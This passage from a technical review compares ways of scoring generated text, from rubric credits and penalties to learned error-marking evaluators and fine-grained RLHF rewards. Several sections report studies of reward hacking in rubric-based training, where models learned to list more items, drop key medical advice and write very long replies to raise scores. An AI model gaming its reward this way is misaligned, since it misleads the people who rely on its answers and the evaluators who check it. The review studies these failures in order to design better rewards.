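| Order | empty and C tie, then A | A, C, empty | C, A, empty |

The deduction score is clearly wrong about the empty summary. Whether Summary A is better than Summary C depends on the reader. A haulier could send a lorry to the closed bridge in June after reading either one, but Summary A at least warns that a closure is coming. A car driver would be better off with Summary C.

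The mixed order also depends on the value of a key fact. At $k$ points per fact, Summary A totals $3k - 12$ and Summary C totals $2k$, so Summary A ranks higher only if a fact is worth more than 12 points. If a fact is worth less than 4 points, Summary A scores below zero, which makes it worse than no summary.

Deducting for omissions fixes the empty summary's score, but it requires the same list of key facts as a credit score. If each missing fact cost 10 points under WMT's rule, the score would be

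$$100 - 10(6 - m) - \text{penalties} = 40 + 10m - \text{penalties}$$

where $m$ is the number of key facts that the summary mentions, rightly or wrongly. This is a credit score that starts at 40. The empty summary would score 40, Summary C 60 and Summary A 65.

### When a guess pays off

The schemes also differ in how they treat a fact that the model is unsure of. Let $g$ be the number of points that a correct statement gains compared with leaving the fact out, and $l$ the number that a wrong statement loses. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, stating the fact raises its expected score when

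$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a scoring rule that falls between pure credit and the mixed score above. On three of its five dimensions, an answer earns full credit for meeting a criterion, half credit for partly meeting it and nothing for an omission, and loses half credit for an error. This rule would give Summary A and Summary C 33% each on the six key facts.

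| Scheme | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Stating the fact pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, ignoring omissions | 0 | 10 | never |
| Deduction, 10 points per omission | 10 | 0 | at any confidence |
| Credit | 5 | 0 | at any confidence |
| Credit minus penalties | 5 | 5 | above 50% |
| The cancer-care rule | 1 | 0.5 | above 33% |

A designer can use this threshold to choose the points. Suppose a wrong closure date does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, both compared with giving no date. Then $l$ should be three times $g$, and the model should give the date only when it is more than 75% sure.

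### Ties and unlisted merits

A deduction score cannot separate two faultless texts. Summary C and a clear summary with all six key facts would both score 100. Such ties become more common as models make fewer errors, which is a particular problem in training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If it samples eight answers and each has an independent 90% chance of being faultless, all eight will score 100 on 43% of prompts, and the model will learn nothing from those prompts. If the chance is 98%, all eight will tie on 85% of prompts.

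*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives indirect evidence that tied scores matter. When the researchers merged all the criteria for an answer into one pass-or-fail test, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the groups of answers. The trained policy covered slightly less of the content required by HealthBench, a set of medical questions (33.5, against 35.0 with several separate tests).

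Credit scores also produce ties when every answer meets every criterion. In *SedarEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed questions that all the models they tried got right or all got wrong. Designers can also add harder criteria to a credit score, whereas under a deduction score no text can score higher than a faultless one.

But somebody has to think of those criteria beforehand. If the list contains only facts, a summary earns nothing extra for opening with the closure, which readers need first. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such lists, cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria will fail to capture some possible standard of quality. No list can therefore suit every purpose, though some may still be good.

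### HealthBench's points

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a well-known scheme with both credits and penalties. It has 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria (Gumus, *EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026).

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge, which can be a person or a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

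$$\frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

with negative results raised to zero.

One of their examples is a question from a clinician whose hemophilia patient keeps bleeding after treatment, with falling blood pressure. The judge found:

| Criterion | Points | Met |
|---|---|---|
| tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences | +10 | no |
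| fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes |
| mentions giving fluids | +7 | yes |
| recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no |

The total is −3 out of 25, so the answer scores zero. If it had also given the dose, it would have scored 5/25, or 20%, without telling the clinician to call for help. Its strengths would then have partly offset a dangerous omission, even though that omission lowered the total by 20 points in all.

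Larger penalties make this harder. Gumus uses the same formula to grade agents that search the medical literature, deducting 6 points for an invented source but awarding only 5 for the correct direction and size of a treatment's effect.

### Criteria as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubrics, or lists of criteria. For each medical or science question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward was the weight of the criteria the answer met divided by the total weight. In a second version, a judge read the whole list and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

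The second version worked best overall. Compared with training on a rating without a list, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms. Another experiment separated the effect of the list from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge used to give its rating | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| the question alone | 23.9% |
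| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| a list written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

So the list helped even without a reference answer, and worked better when its writer had one.

The pitfalls added much less. Gunjal and colleagues mostly worded them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned credit for avoiding the mistake. With three essential criteria, three important ones and one pitfall, a blank answer would earn 0.9 of 6 points, or 15%. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls in training. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to predict which mistakes will matter.

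Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later found a similar imbalance in other rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, while only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. They argue that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

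They then trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge. When three stronger models compared the answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. These results fit the theory that the rubrics had too few penalties, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding penalties would solve the problem.

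### Adding points or grouping them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding the points. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as it changed when they only reworded an answer. A model could therefore drop its main advice, name another item and still get a higher reward.

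After training, the model's score on HealthBench's usual criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

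The researchers' solution, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. They compared several versions, using another language model as the judge:

| Reward | Physicians' agreed criteria | HealthBench's usual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
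| points added separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| points added separately, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping helped, but shortening the answers barely made a difference. However, an overall score from a judge given the original list worked as well as ProRubric, so strict groups are probably not essential. All the trained versions still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

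The same limit appears in the bridge example. If the three facts about the closure formed one group, Summary A would still earn 50% from the other three facts. Correcting the date alone would add nothing to its score, because the summary would still get the traffic wrong and omit the buses. Grouping stops a model from earning partial credit for an important decision, but it also removes the reward for partial progress.

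Chen and colleagues describe two other ways to change the penalties. Rubicon is a library of over 10,000 criteria, and failing some of them can veto the reward. DR Tulu adds new negative criteria during training as the policy learns to exploit the old ones. This avoids having to predict every fault, but DR Tulu can penalise a new fault only after detecting it.

### Weighted points for long answers

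Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, borrow from exam marking. Their method, WIMPE, splits a reference answer into scoring points and gives each a weight $w_i$ of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). A language model then decides whether the answer covers each point fully, partly or not at all, and whether it contradicts the point ($p_i = 1$) or not (0). The coverage score works like the weighted recall of Jafari and colleagues, with half credit for partial coverage. A second score measures contradiction:

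$$\text{contradiction} = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the bridge story, suppose the lorry limit and start date each have a weight of 3, the bus exemption 2, and the other three facts 1 each. Summary A covers 3 of 11 points (27%) and contradicts 6 (55%). Summary C covers 2 (18%) and contradicts none. A strict judge might count "all traffic" as also contradicting the bus exemption, which would raise Summary A's contradiction score to 73%.

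WIMPE's two scores rank the summaries in opposite orders, and the framework doesn't specify which ranking to use. Yu and colleagues also calculate a merged score, but it combines coverage with a general rating of the answer and leaves out the contradiction score. A contradicted point can therefore lower the merged score only by reducing coverage or the general rating.

They tested the method on ten kinds of task, including summaries of meetings and questions about contracts. Coverage matched the reference rankings better than contradiction did on seven of the ten. This may mean that differences in quality between long answers usually come more from missing information than from contradictions, but the reference rankings came from GPT-4o, not from people. The test also used answers that GPT-4o had ranked far apart, which are easier to put in order.

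The importance weights had little effect on the coverage correlation. Giving every point the same weight lowered it only from 0.545 to 0.540 for financial questions and from 0.338 to 0.333 for questions about several documents, and raised it from 0.582 to 0.592 for meeting summaries. Yu and colleagues report noticeable drops without the weights, but these results suggest that choosing the right points matters more than weighting them.

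### Where to put zero

A score that deducts for errors measures distance from a perfect text, even if a perfect text scores 100. This suits text that someone has to correct before publication. A score that credits strengths puts zero at an empty text. This suits advice that a user could do without, because a negative score then means the advice is worse than no answer. Designers can also put zero at a standard template, as CRIMSON does with a normal X-ray report.

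A rubric can easily give an empty answer a score other than zero. Gumus tested for this by sending empty answers to the judge, which should have found that they met no criteria. For 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied a penalty. Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and the final check found no such errors among 745 criteria. HealthBench's hemophilia example would not pass this check, because a blank answer also fails to direct the user to emergency help.

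Moving zero doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Suppose an answer earns $p$ of $P$ positive points and incurs $n$ of $N$ penalty points. HealthBench's score before any limit is $(p - n)/P$. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each penalty avoided:

$$\frac{p + (N - n)}{P + N}$$

An answer that earns no credit and incurs no penalties scores 0 under HealthBench's formula and $N/(P + N)$ under theirs. For any one question, though, both scores depend only on $p - n$, so they rank the answers identically. They also give the same training signal under the usual form of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

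A floor at zero does change the signal because, like the caps on deduction scores, it hides differences between the worst answers.

The average score also depends on when the floor is applied. Ravichandran and colleagues apply it to each answer. For HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark built from clinicians' chats, *InclusionMed* (2026) averages the scores first and applies the floor only to the mean. With scores of 0.9 and −0.5 and a floor of zero, the average would be 0.45 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Applying the floor last is better when harmful answers should count against a system more than blank ones.

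### Which tasks suit which score

The main argument for deducting for errors is that they are easier to locate and agree on than merits. An annotator can point to a wrong date, such as "1 July", check it against the newspaper item and tell an editor what to change. A merit such as good selection is a quality of the whole summary, so the annotator has no specific span to mark.

The evidence on agreement is mixed. Song and colleagues used one dataset in which annotators had labeled factual errors and another in which they had checked key facts. Agreement was 0.58 for the errors and 0.66 for the key facts. These figures use different statistics and different summaries, so they don't show which task is easier.

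Some errors are also much easier to judge than others. In Gumus's benchmark, a program checks whether an agent retrieved each source it cites, but a language model has to judge whether a source is relevant. A second language model regraded the answers from the main test and agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. Most of the disagreements were about the penalty for irrelevant sources, and these changed the ranking of the agents.

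The argument for crediting strengths is that one long text is often better than another because of its insight, selection of material and fit to the reader. A faultless list of facts about the bridge could be much less useful than a summary that tells hauliers what they need to know. Most credit scores don't measure these strengths well because their criteria mainly check for particular content. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges who applied a detailed rubric to the whole text did better than judges who checked each item separately. Comparing whole texts, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did, is probably a better way to assess these strengths than writing a longer list of criteria.

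Deduction works well for translations, transcripts and other texts whose source determines nearly everything they should contain. Summaries need a score for strengths as well as one for errors, because their writers have to choose what to include. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative, for example "3 of 6 key facts, 12 penalty points" for Summary A and "2 of 6 key facts, no penalty points" for Summary C. Fan and colleagues' rubrics keep scoring points and penalty points apart, which lets a developer distinguish a good answer with a serious fault from a poor answer with some correct details.

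Medical or legal advice needs a list of what the answer must contain, with a gate for dangerous errors. For essays and literary writing, a comparison of whole texts should determine most of the score, with deductions for any factual errors. Additive rubrics may still be useful for training writers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, they lowered the quality score, measured on separate criteria, by 28.9 points in medicine but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not establish why.

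## Models that find, type and grade errors

A person can mark the errors in perhaps a few dozen summaries a day, but training a language model can require scores for hundreds of thousands of texts. Learned evaluators do this marking automatically. Developers build them by training a model on synthetic errors or human annotations, or by prompting a large language model, whose output can then train a smaller one. Many produce scores that agree well with human scores, but often list different errors from the ones people find.

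### Training on synthetic errors

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *SESCORE2*, avoided human ratings by damaging good sentences automatically. Their program took a sentence from a collection of translations, picked a similar one, and worked out which insertions, deletions and replacements would turn the first into the second. It then applied up to five of these edits, so "I like dogs" might become "I like cats".

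Each minor change subtracted 1 point and each major change subtracted 5. To grade an insertion or replacement, the program hid the new words and had a separate language model estimate their probability from the rest of the sentence and the same sentence in another language. The change was minor if the average probability was at least 0.1, and major otherwise. A deletion was minor if it removed only common words with little meaning, such as "of". The total score could not fall below −25, and a model learned to predict it from the original and damaged sentences.

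The resulting evaluator, SEScore2, needs a correct reference text for comparison and outputs only a score, not a list of errors. Its scores had an average Kendall's τ correlation of 0.279 with human scores across tests of translation, speech translation, dialogue and text generated from data. BLEURT, an older evaluator trained on human ratings, averaged 0.278.

The grading rule measures how surprising a word is, which is a poor guide to how much harm the error does. Changing "1 June" to "1 July" or "two piers" to "three piers" would probably count as a major error in either case, because both changes are unlikely given the source, but only the wrong date would mislead a haulier.

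### Training on human annotations

xCOMET, an evaluator for translations, learned from errors that people had marked. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, first trained it on about a million translations with overall ratings, then on 176,000 examples with marked errors. Real critical errors were rare, so they added artificial ones, such as unrelated sentences and phrases repeated up to ten times. The last stage used about 25,000 examples with especially careful annotations.

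The model tags each token of a translation as correct, minor, major or critical. A program then joins neighboring faulty tokens into a span and gives the span the most severe level found in it. If $c$ is the number of spans at each level, the penalty and score are

$$e = c_{\text{minor}} + 5c_{\text{major}} + 10c_{\text{critical}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max\left(0, \frac{25 - e}{25}\right)$$

Joining neighboring errors can make the score wrong. Summary A has two major and two minor errors, which should give a penalty of 12 and a score of 0.52. But the repeated sentence about the cracks is next to the sentence about the market, so the program would join these two minor errors into one minor span, and the score would be 0.56. If the model tagged even one word in either sentence as major, the whole span would become major and the score would fall to 0.40.

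xCOMET also predicts overall scores directly. When a reference translation is available, the score from the spans makes up only 2/9 of the final score, and three direct predictions make up the rest. The list of spans therefore doesn't fully explain the final score. The tags also record severity without type, so a developer would see that "1 July" is a major error but not what kind.

### Prompting and distilling large models

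Fernandes and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2023 with AutoMQM. They gave Google's PaLM-2 models a source text, its translation and a few annotated examples, and asked them to identify the words in each error, along with its type and severity. A program then calculated the score with roughly the usual weights of 5 and 1. Without examples, the models' answers were often uninformative or hard for a program to read. Results improved as examples were added, up to four.

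Asking models to identify errors also produced more varied scores. When Fernandes and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100, the models nearly always chose one of a few numbers, such as 90 or 95. The scores calculated from the errors found with AutoMQM were distributed more like human scores.

Calling a large model for every text is expensive, so other researchers used such models to train smaller ones. InstructScore, also from 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data from GPT-4 to list and explain translation errors. TIGERScore did the same for a wider range of tasks and, unlike InstructScore, needed no reference text. Both depended on a commercial model for training data, so they were difficult to reproduce after the company changed or withdrew that model.

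*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) replaces the commercial model with five open ones, including Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large 2. Each model examines a text for one quality at a time, such as factual consistency or conciseness. It marks the faulty words, explains each fault, grades it from 1 to 5 and then rates the whole text. A sixth model merges the error lists, combining marks that describe the same problem in about the same place. The merger excludes the list of any model whose overall rating is far from the average. The final score is the average of the five overall ratings.

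Kartáč and colleagues ran this group of models on the output of more than a hundred systems. The texts came from 15 datasets and included summaries, dialogue, stories, answers to questions and text generated from data. They used the resulting set of about 38,000 examples to train Llama 3.1 8B to do the same job alone. Training took six hours on one GPU.

### Filtering the errors

A model's first list of errors often contains false alarms. *MQM-APE* filters them out by testing whether each correction improves the translation. For each error, the model corrects the translation and compares the corrected version with the uncorrected one. It does this in both orders because models can favor a text for its position. If the corrected version is no better, *MQM-APE* drops the error from the list.

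Suppose an evaluator wrongly flagged "7–2" in Summary A. Changing the vote would make the summary worse, so the method should drop the false alarm. But if the model also corrected "1 July" while changing the vote, the new version might win and the method would keep the false alarm. The researchers suspect that such simultaneous corrections limited the benefit for one of their models. The method also cannot add errors that the first list missed. Because the same model does all three jobs, it may repeat the same misunderstanding at each step.

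The filter improved scores, while dropping errors at random lowered them, so the benefit didn't come merely from shorter lists. But the share of marked words that human annotators had also marked rose by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and the extra steps generated about twice as much text as the original evaluation.

FACET, which Kim and colleagues built with GPT-4.1 mini, checks a translation in three passes. The accuracy pass reads the source and the translation, while the fluency pass reads only the translation, so that errors in meaning don't affect how the model judges the language. The consistency pass reads the whole translated document and looks for names and terms that change. A program then discards the mildest consistency errors and merges the three lists. It also searches the text for each error the model quotes, because the character positions the model gives might be wrong.

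A German translation of a Czech article about a workshop that made files (the metal tools) called the building a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. The consistency pass flagged the conflict, but the accuracy pass missed both mistranslations. Separate passes can therefore catch an error in one form and miss it in another. For summaries, one pass could similarly check for repetition in the summary alone, while another checks its dates against the source.

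### Whether the score follows the list

AutoMQM, FACET and TIGERScore calculate their scores from the listed errors. In OpeNLGauge, the models write the errors first and then choose an overall rating. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) found that the errors often don't explain the rating.

Three open models evaluated summaries and stories in this way, then chose new ratings after the researchers edited their error lists. Raising the severity of every error by one level changed the rating in only 13–34% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a maximum-severity error that covered the whole text, with an explanation that it completely compromised the quality, changed the rating in 19–71% of cases. Some texts already had the lowest rating, so a harsher list couldn't lower it. Removing errors also lowered the rating in some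 cases, usually 1–3%.

The wording of an error's explanation generally affected the ratings more than the error's severity number did. Raising the severity from 3 to 5 might have no effect, while a more alarming description of the same error could lower the rating.

Calculating the score from the listed errors by a fixed rule ensures that the two match, but the list can still be wrong and the score may be less accurate. Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore's totals always follow its list but correlate less well with human judgments.

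### Good scores from wrong lists

*MQM-APE* gives the clearest comparison of scores and lists. The researchers tested eight models on translations that people had already annotated. The table shows five of them after filtering:

| Model | Pairs of systems in the right order | Pairs of translations in the right order | Marked words that people also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88.3% | 54.2% | 10.3% |
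| Qwen1.5 72B | 85.8% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.0% | 53.3% | 17.2% |
| Tower 13B | 85.0% | 52.3% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.2% | 51.0% | 10.4% |

Mixtral ranked translation systems most accurately, but people had marked only about a tenth of the words it marked as errors. Tower's marks were twice as precise, though it ranked the systems less accurately.

xCOMET also ranks systems well but locates errors poorly. The larger version put 81.9% of system pairs in the right order, and 81.0% when it used only the score calculated from its error spans. Those spans matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4 prompted in the style of AutoMQM.

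An evaluator can list the wrong errors and still produce an accurate score, because different errors can add up to the same total. The correct list for Summary A totals 12 penalty points, excluding the omission. Suppose an evaluator marks "7–2" and "two piers" as major errors and "4 March" and "£1.2m" as minor ones. That list also totals 12, but all four details are correct, and a developer who followed it would damage the summary without fixing the closure date.

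Comparing systems by average penalty can hide an evaluator's false alarms. Suppose the real penalty averages 3 points per text for one system and 5 for another. An evaluator that finds half of the real penalty and adds 4 false points to every text would report averages of 5.5 and 6.5. It would rank the systems correctly, although most of the points it deducted from each were false.

A good score correlation therefore shows that worse texts tend to get larger penalties, not that the listed errors are real. That is enough to rank systems but not to tell a model which words to change.

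The low overlap with human marks somewhat exaggerates the problem, because careful people also mark different words from one another. In the comparison of human translation annotators described earlier, the highest overlap was an F1 of only 0.51. In addition, a real error that an evaluator finds counts as a false alarm if the human annotator missed it. Experts can avoid this miscount by reviewing each marked span directly.

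Kartáč and colleagues ran such a review on 40 basketball reports. Five experts checked every error that three evaluators had listed:

| Evaluator | Errors listed | Marked words contained an error | Explanation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpeNLGauge, group of models | 366 | 83% | 63% |
| OpeNLGauge, small trained model | 308 | 72% | 39% |
| TIGERScore | 65 | 32% | 38% |

TIGERScore's low figure comes mainly from the 42 errors for which it marked no words. The small OpeNLGauge model learned to score text better than it learned to explain its scores. On a separate test of factual consistency in summaries, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.651, close to the 0.689 of the group of models that trained it. However, its share of correct explanations was far lower than the group's. The experts checked only the errors that the evaluators listed, so their review gives no estimate of how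 many were missed.

### Marking too much or too little

Kasner and colleagues compared language models with skilled human annotators on translations, propaganda and text generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with the annotators, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. Individual models can do much worse.

*Real-World Summarization* tested how well models mark errors in short highlights written from hotel descriptions. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, while two groups of crowdworkers marked 320 and 315. GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons and was especially likely to call correct details wrong. Gemma 3 marked only 178 errors. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient and showing them a correct highlight increased the number of marks.

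GPT-4o marked far more than the crowdworkers did. On the shorter hotel descriptions, its marks overlapped with the crowdworkers' about as well as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other. This overlap is weak evidence that GPT-4o's marks were right, because experts had found that the crowdworkers were already marking too much.

An evaluator that marks too many errors also becomes less precise as texts improve. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, it catches 180 and raises 40 false alarms, so 82% of its flags are right. If only 20 are faulty, it catches 18 and raises 49 false alarms, so just 27% are right. An evaluator tested on a weak model's output may therefore be unsuitable for a better model's output.

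Rare failures are also hard for people to find. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that both models and crowdworkers struggled to pick out poor long texts, although the models did better overall. Panels of the strongest models agreed with developers' judgments more than panels of cheaper models did.

### Naming the type

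Annotators and models can mark the right words as an error but give the error the wrong type. On the longer hotel descriptions, the overlap between the two groups of crowdworkers was about 0.34, and it fell to 0.20 when the error types also had to match. GPT-4o's overlap fell from 0.19 to 0.09 with one group and from 0.26 to 0.08 with the other.

Ramnath and colleagues tested each error type separately on their conversation summaries. They asked a model whether each sentence contained the error or, for missing turns, whether the summary had left out each turn. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries. This is the average of the share of faulty summaries recognized as faulty and the share of sound ones recognized as sound, so guessing would give 50%.

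| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% |
| speaker's statement presented as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| details linked wrongly | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% |

All three models performed close to chance on changed meaning, the type that would cover "1 July" in Summary A. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate small changes more than their annotators did. A wrong date is much clearer than many such changes, so GPT-5 might still catch it. An average over all error types would hide the models' weakness on changed meaning. The models also only had to recognize one type at a time, which may be easier than choosing the right type from a list.

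These tests date from February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The most recent evidence in this field is the CT study described earlier, in which models as new as GPT-6 Astra agreed with radiologists on significant errors about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. The study covers only one kind of text, and its agreement figures are for the number of errors, not for which words were marked or which error types were assigned.

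### Grading severity

An evaluator can find an error, name it correctly and still give it the wrong weight. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chinese descriptions of people in photographs. The main experiment had eight photographs and four faulty descriptions of each, all made by changing one Chinese character to give the wrong age, gender, clothing color or type of clothing.

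Twenty-five students rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing them with either the photograph or a correct description. GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, did both tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 saw only text. Everyone gave gender errors the lowest ratings, so the table shows how many points higher the other errors scored:

| Rater | Color | Age | Type of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
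| People | 10 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Doubao | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 16 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 13 | 24 |

People rated a wrong color as much worse than a wrong age. Of the four models, only Doubao clearly ranked them the same way, and it separated the error types less sharply than people did. Sun and colleagues suggest that models lack the visual experience that makes a wrong color striking. But people ranked color errors as more severe than age errors even when they saw only text, so the photographs cannot fully explain their ranking.

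The human ranking isn't a fixed standard either. In an earlier study with a similar design, people judged color errors more severe than gender errors. Participants in both studies rated the quality of descriptions that no one would act on, so a model that copied their ratings exactly could still misjudge which mistakes would harm someone who relied on the text, such as a haulier.

Models also tend to overstate the severity of some errors. Wang's check of factual answers found many more "severe" errors than a human rater did, and several models treated harmless rewording in radiology reports as significant. If such a model supplied the reward, it would penalize the policy for trivial faults as heavily as for major errors.

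### What to check before using an evaluator as a reward

Reinforcement learning usually compares several answers to the same prompt, so ranking whole systems is the wrong test for an evaluator used in training. In the *MQM-APE* results, models that ranked more than 83% of system pairs correctly did so for only about 50–55% of pairs of translations of the same sentence. The sentence-level measure counts ties, and random scores would get about 33%, so the models did better than chance. Developers should test evaluators on several answers to the same prompt from the policy they plan to train.

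People should then review a sample of the errors that the evaluator listed in those answers, to measure its rate of false alarms, and a sample of the texts in which it found none, to see what it misses. Developers need separate results for each error type and severity level, because an evaluator that detects repetition reliably may do little better than chance on changed meaning. They should repeat the review during training, because as the model makes fewer real errors, false alarms become a larger share of the errors listed.

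Small edits can show whether the score changes when it should. Correcting "1 July" in Summary A should remove one major error and no others. Replacing "£1.2m" with "£1.2 million" should change nothing. Deleting the first sentence would remove two major errors, so the score would rise unless a separate check of key facts penalizes the lost information.

Artificial errors are useful for testing these models but can be too easy to find. Guerreiro and colleagues changed numbers in otherwise clean translations, and xCOMET missed at most about 3% of the changes. However, its marks on ordinary translations matched people's poorly. The test set should therefore include mistakes that models have made.

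Developers should also check whether an evaluator is biased toward one style of writing. Among the systems FACET ranked, machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or FACET may be biased toward text that stays close to the source. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to help them tell which. Before training on an evaluator's scores, a developer could have people compare some of the texts without knowing who wrote them.

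## Training a model on typed errors

Typed errors can be used to train a model by giving it a separate reward for each type of error, placed near the words containing the error. Wu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Later researchers have added severity and replaced the human annotators with models, but they still have to choose how many rewards to use, where to place them and how to weight them.

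### Three error types and three reward models

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. The policy was T5-large, a small model first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked errors in its answers to another 3,353 questions, using five labels for spans: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable and incoherent. Wu and colleagues merged these labels into two error types, according to whether an annotator needs the passages to detect the error, and used missing information as a third type.

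| Error type | Unit that receives a reward | Agreement between two workers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | clause | 83% | +1 or −1 |
| incorrect or unverifiable fact | sentence | 92% | +1 or −1 |
| missing information | whole answer | 85% | any number |

A clause here is simply a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons.

Workers checked facts only in text that they hadn't marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They would therefore not check Summary A's irrelevant sentence about the medieval market against the source. Of the spans they marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% had factual errors, and part of that gap comes from this rule.

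A separate reward model was trained for each error type. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers in 70.9% of pairs. A fourth model, trained for comparison on workers' overall preferences between answers, matched those preferences in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

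Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than any single type of error. That is plausible, but the completeness pairs came from a program that matched answers to source sentences, and such labels are probably more regular than people's choices. The factuality figure is also less impressive than it looks, because about 68% of the sentences in that model's training data had no factual error. A model that never reported an error would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

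A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same data and the same three error types, and found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than highly accurate ones.

### The combined reward

The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

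The first sum runs over the error types $k$, and the second over the $L_k$ segments of the answer $y$ for type $k$. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so a sentence gets its factuality reward at its final token. $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the reward model's output for the segment, given the question and passages $x$. The weight $w_k$ is 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. All three rewards rose during training with these weights.

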